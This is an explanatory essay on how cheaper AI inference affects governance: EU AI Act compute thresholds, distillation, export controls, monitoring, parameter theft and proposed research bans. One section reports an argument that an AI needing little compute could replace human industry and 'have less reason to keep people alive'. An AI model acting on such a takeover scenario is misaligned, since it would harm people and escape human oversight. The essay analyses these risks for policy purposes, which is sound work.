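The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents. The rule, given in the European Commission's *Article 51* (as amended up to July 2026), doesn't mention running cost. Training a network of 10¹¹ parameters on 10¹³ tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the presumption doesn't apply to that network, whether it runs on a rack of accelerators or a laptop.

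The Commission can also designate a model as risky on grounds other than the threshold, and it can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Developers can contest the presumption by showing that their model isn't dangerous (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission's guidelines treat a smaller or more efficient version of a general-purpose model as general-purpose too, so compressing a model doesn't take it outside the law. But the general-purpose category is broader than systemic risk and carries lighter duties.

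Distillation is harder to deal with. A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes the computation for generating synthetic training data in the total, but this adds very little. If DeepSeek-R1 wrote 800,000 worked answers of 10,000 tokens each, it would use about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The student model is unlikely to reach the threshold through its own training either, since a 27-billion-parameter model would have to train on more than 60 trillion tokens. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among ways to get comparable abilities while staying below the legal limits.

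Cheap running creates another gap, because a model trained below the threshold may match one trained above it if it reasons for longer, as Toby Ord points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If running became 100 times cheaper, a user could buy 100 times as much reasoning for the same money. Performance levels off as reasoning increases, however. Ord doubts that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation, though developers are quickly finding ways to use more.

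*Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to examine but can't be the only form of control. It proposes also monitoring and restricting the running of models. Both are much easier to do in a data centre than on a home computer.

### Which controls would weaken

Limits on chip exports are meant to keep a country short of computing power. If running a model took a hundredth of the computation and memory, the chips a country already had could run 100 times as many copies, and its gaming PCs might run some too. The limits would still slow its training of new models.

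Monitoring would also lose much of its reach. At present, people who run very large models often have to rent chips, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as an opportunity to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities. A cloud company can also cut a customer off, as Amazon did to the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Neither measure would affect someone with a copy of the model's parameters and a PC that can run it. But running a million copies would still require a large cluster, so monitoring could still catch the largest operations.

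Recalling a released model is already nearly impossible. Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model's parameters an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Authorities can at least look for people who have a server while a model needs one, but if it runs on a gaming card, they would have to look for a file on an ordinary home computer.

Limits on large training runs would be less affected. On the strict reading of the hardware overhang argument, the cheap system is made by shrinking an expensive one, so it can't exist if nobody trains the expensive one. Cheap running makes these limits more important, because training becomes the last stage at which a government can realistically intervene. Both Barnett and Scher's group want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, since controlling its use afterwards would mean monitoring much smaller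 groups of chips.

Limits on large training runs also become less effective as training an AI to a given ability takes less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI could be trained on one gaming GPU, these limits wouldn't affect it.

Protecting parameters before release would also still work, and failing to protect them would do more harm. But a developer that shrinks its private models to save money also makes them easier to steal, because smaller files take less time to copy. At 100 megabits a second, copying 1 TB takes about 22 hours, while copying 20 GB takes less than half an hour.

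### The access effect and the performance effect

Greater efficiency helps both rich and poor developers. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance, so the biggest spenders also advance.

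Their model covers the cost of training. It treats performance as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where i is the money spent on computation, fₕ converts money into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips raise fₕ and better algorithms raise fₐ. One of their examples is an image classifier with 93 per cent accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a training run and a small group can spend $10,000. Training a model to have some ability X would cost $1 billion today, and that cost falls tenfold each year.

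| Year | Cost of reaching X | Small group | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Can't reach X | Can't reach X |
| 1 | $100 million | Can't reach X | Reaches X |
| 3 | $1 million | Can't reach X | Can afford 100 times what X needs |
| 5 | $10,000 | Reaches X | Can afford 10,000 times what X needs |

The company gets X four years before the group does. In general, the delay is

years = ln(ratio of budgets) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency),

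which here is ln 10,000/ln 10 = 4. If efficiency improved a hundredfold each year, the delay would be only two years. The company could still afford 10,000 times as much computation, but everyone else would have half as long to prepare for the group having X.

If a model became cheaper to run, large companies could run more copies of it, and some people with little hardware could start running it. Suppose a model needs $250,000 of chips, a company owns $1 billion of them, and a home user owns a $2,500 graphics card. The company can run 4,000 copies and the home user none. If the model became 100 times cheaper to run, the company could run 400,000 copies and the home user one. If the model's parameters were public, the home user wouldn't have to wait for training to become affordable. Pilz and colleagues note that publishing parameters lets others skip the investment in training, and that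 nobody can reverse the publication.

### Does the leaders' advantage last?

Pilz and colleagues expected big spenders to keep their lead unless performance reached a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them achieves almost nothing. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that diminishing returns similarly shrink big spenders' lead in AI in general. It concludes that restricting computing power may not stop frontier abilities from becoming available to everyone.

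Whether that is right depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the earlier paper, proves that if a score has an upper limit and never falls as computation increases, the gap in scores between big and small spenders eventually shrinks to nothing. If the score has no limit, the gap can last or grow.

As two models improve, the gap between their scores on a short task can shrink while the gap between the longest tasks they can finish grows. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and the small model fails one step in 1,000 while the large model fails one in 2,000. On a ten-step task, they succeed 99.0 and 99.5 per cent of the time. The longest tasks they can finish half the time have about 693 and 1,386 steps. If both models become ten times more reliable, their scores on the ten-step task rise to 99.90 and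 99.95 per cent, so the gap almost disappears. But their longest tasks grow to about 6,930 and 13,860 steps, and that gap is ten times wider than before.

This is a mathematical result, not a test on real models. In practice, models small enough to run at home match frontier models' scores on common tests about 6 to 12 months later. But many of those tests have a maximum score, so the measured gap narrows somewhat as frontier models approach it.

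The effect of cheap running on control depends on whether a dangerous ability is more like the ten-step task or the longest task. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some harms need only a fixed level of skill, such as enough to guide a beginner through the main steps of making a weapon. Export limits would delay a rival from reaching that level but not stop it. Other harms have no obvious ceiling. For example, there is no clear limit to how many targets an attacker could hit at once, so a lead in computing power could keep its value.

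### Would stronger AI in responsible hands protect people?

Because of the performance effect, whenever a gaming PC can run a capable AI, a large company can run a much better one. Some people conclude that they needn't worry about the AI on the PC, because what matters is the balance of power between careless individuals and hopefully responsible organisations.

Byrnes disagrees. He argues that making a pandemic or wrecking an ecosystem takes a fixed level of skill, whether or not a cleverer AI exists elsewhere, and that an AI as good at science as John von Neumann is probably near that level. A cleverer AI helps only if its owners use it to make the world harder to attack, and they might fail to cooperate, find that attack is easier than defence, or never try. He compares this to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Governments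 haven't banned it, even though they have plenty of clever people and a great deal of power.

He also makes the less familiar argument that running cost affects how long an AI would need people. Before it could get rid of them, an AI would need another way to keep the power on and replace broken chips. If controlling one robot took 10,000 high-end GPUs, the AI would depend on human industry for a long time. If one GPU were enough, a single robot might build a second from scrap, and the AI would have less reason to keep people alive.

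Pilz and colleagues give the best answer to his main argument. They argue that the leading developers will find a dangerous ability first, which gives everyone some time to prepare. Companies could test new models, warn governments, and use their best models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Governments could require DNA suppliers to screen orders, so that knowing how to make a pathogen isn't enough to obtain one.

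How much this helps depends on the length of the delay and the type of threat. Developers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, so even a six-month delay is valuable, although many organisations install repairs late. Biological threats are harder to counter, and Pilz and colleagues themselves say that a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. Scher and colleagues add that attackers may have a period of advantage even where defence eventually wins.

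Early access is therefore useful, but it answers Byrnes's argument only if people use the time before the ability reaches home computers. A sudden fall in running cost would make that time shorter than the usual trend suggests.

### Could society choose not to do the research?

One participant in an online forum debate argued that dangerous AI on home computers is avoidable without total surveillance. He said society could stop efficiency research if it was leading to that outcome. It could also stop making chips more efficient, or use the intervening decades to develop computers that block dangerous code while keeping their owners' data private. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He was about 85 per cent confident that curbing large industrial investment would be enough, without policing independent researchers.

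Critics replied that nuclear research is less restricted than he thought. Scientists have studied using lasers to enrich uranium since the 1970s, and as far as one critic knew, basic research that might lead to a cheap method is legal everywhere. Another critic thought that people could test ideas for more efficient AI on small amounts of hardware, so a government would have to suppress research or publications. The participants eventually traced much of their disagreement to whether a far more efficient kind of AI could come from theoretical work or would need industrial spending.

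They were mainly discussing training. Research on running costs would be harder to stop, because it needs only a copy of a finished network.

The same participant suggested that AI chips costing more than $1,000 should run only code that an authority has approved. He compared this to phones and games consoles, which already run only approved software. One critic called the rule far more intrusive than nuclear inspections because it would apply to many more people, but accepted that little would change if unrestricted ordinary processors remained on sale. The rule would cover the best new gaming cards, but not machines that people already own.

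Scher and colleagues propose to ban some AI research. Their treaty would prohibit work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Their reason is that if the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the largest group of chips that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, it would be about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They also worry that single breakthroughs, including any that make much better use of computation at running time, might come with little warning. They cite another group's estimate that the transformer alone equalled about two years of ordinary progress.

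Enforcement would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher's group thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett, who helped write the treaty, acknowledges several problems in his later paper. Researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into secret military programmes. If AI systems could do the research themselves, watching human researchers would achieve much less.

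Limiting hardware instead of research would avoid some of these problems, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits on computing power would dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms. It also notes that such limits delay the benefits of AI along with the risks. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and could help authoritarian governments, though they think an unrestricted race would concentrate power even more. Their case depends heavily on their view that superintelligence carries a serious risk of human extinction, so someone who thinks that risk is very small would have little reason to accept the treaty's drawbacks.

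### What people would gain from cheap running

People who run a model at home don't have to send their medical questions or private letters to a company. They can use it without an internet connection, and nobody can withdraw it or raise its price. Pilz and colleagues expect wider access to produce more varied uses, because individuals and small research groups have broader interests than companies. Independent researchers can also examine a model more closely if they can afford to run it themselves.

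Making AI cheaper to run usually reduces the energy used per answer, but moving the work from a data centre to a home can increase it. An RTX 4090 that draws 450 watts and generates 60 tokens a second uses 7.5 joules per token. A data-centre chip that draws 700 watts and generates 2,000 tokens a second for many users, the rate devrandom assumed for a 70-billion-parameter model, uses 0.35 joules per token. That is about a twentieth as much, before counting cooling and the rest of the server. Total energy use could also rise if cheaper answers led people to ask for many more of them.

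Cheap running could also reduce the power of the companies that own the largest clusters. Fogelson and colleagues warn that if the best AI stays expensive, its owners can dictate who uses it and on what terms. People with their own copies would depend less on those owners. But a home user with one copy would still be competing with a company that could run 400,000.

Cheap running also wouldn't give the public much say over which models exist. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the organisations with the most computing power also decide what to build and how to evaluate it, and suggests publicly owned computers as one remedy. The European Union, for instance, has begun to offer time on its supercomputers for training AI. Cheap running wouldn't replace that support, because somebody would still have to pay for the training.
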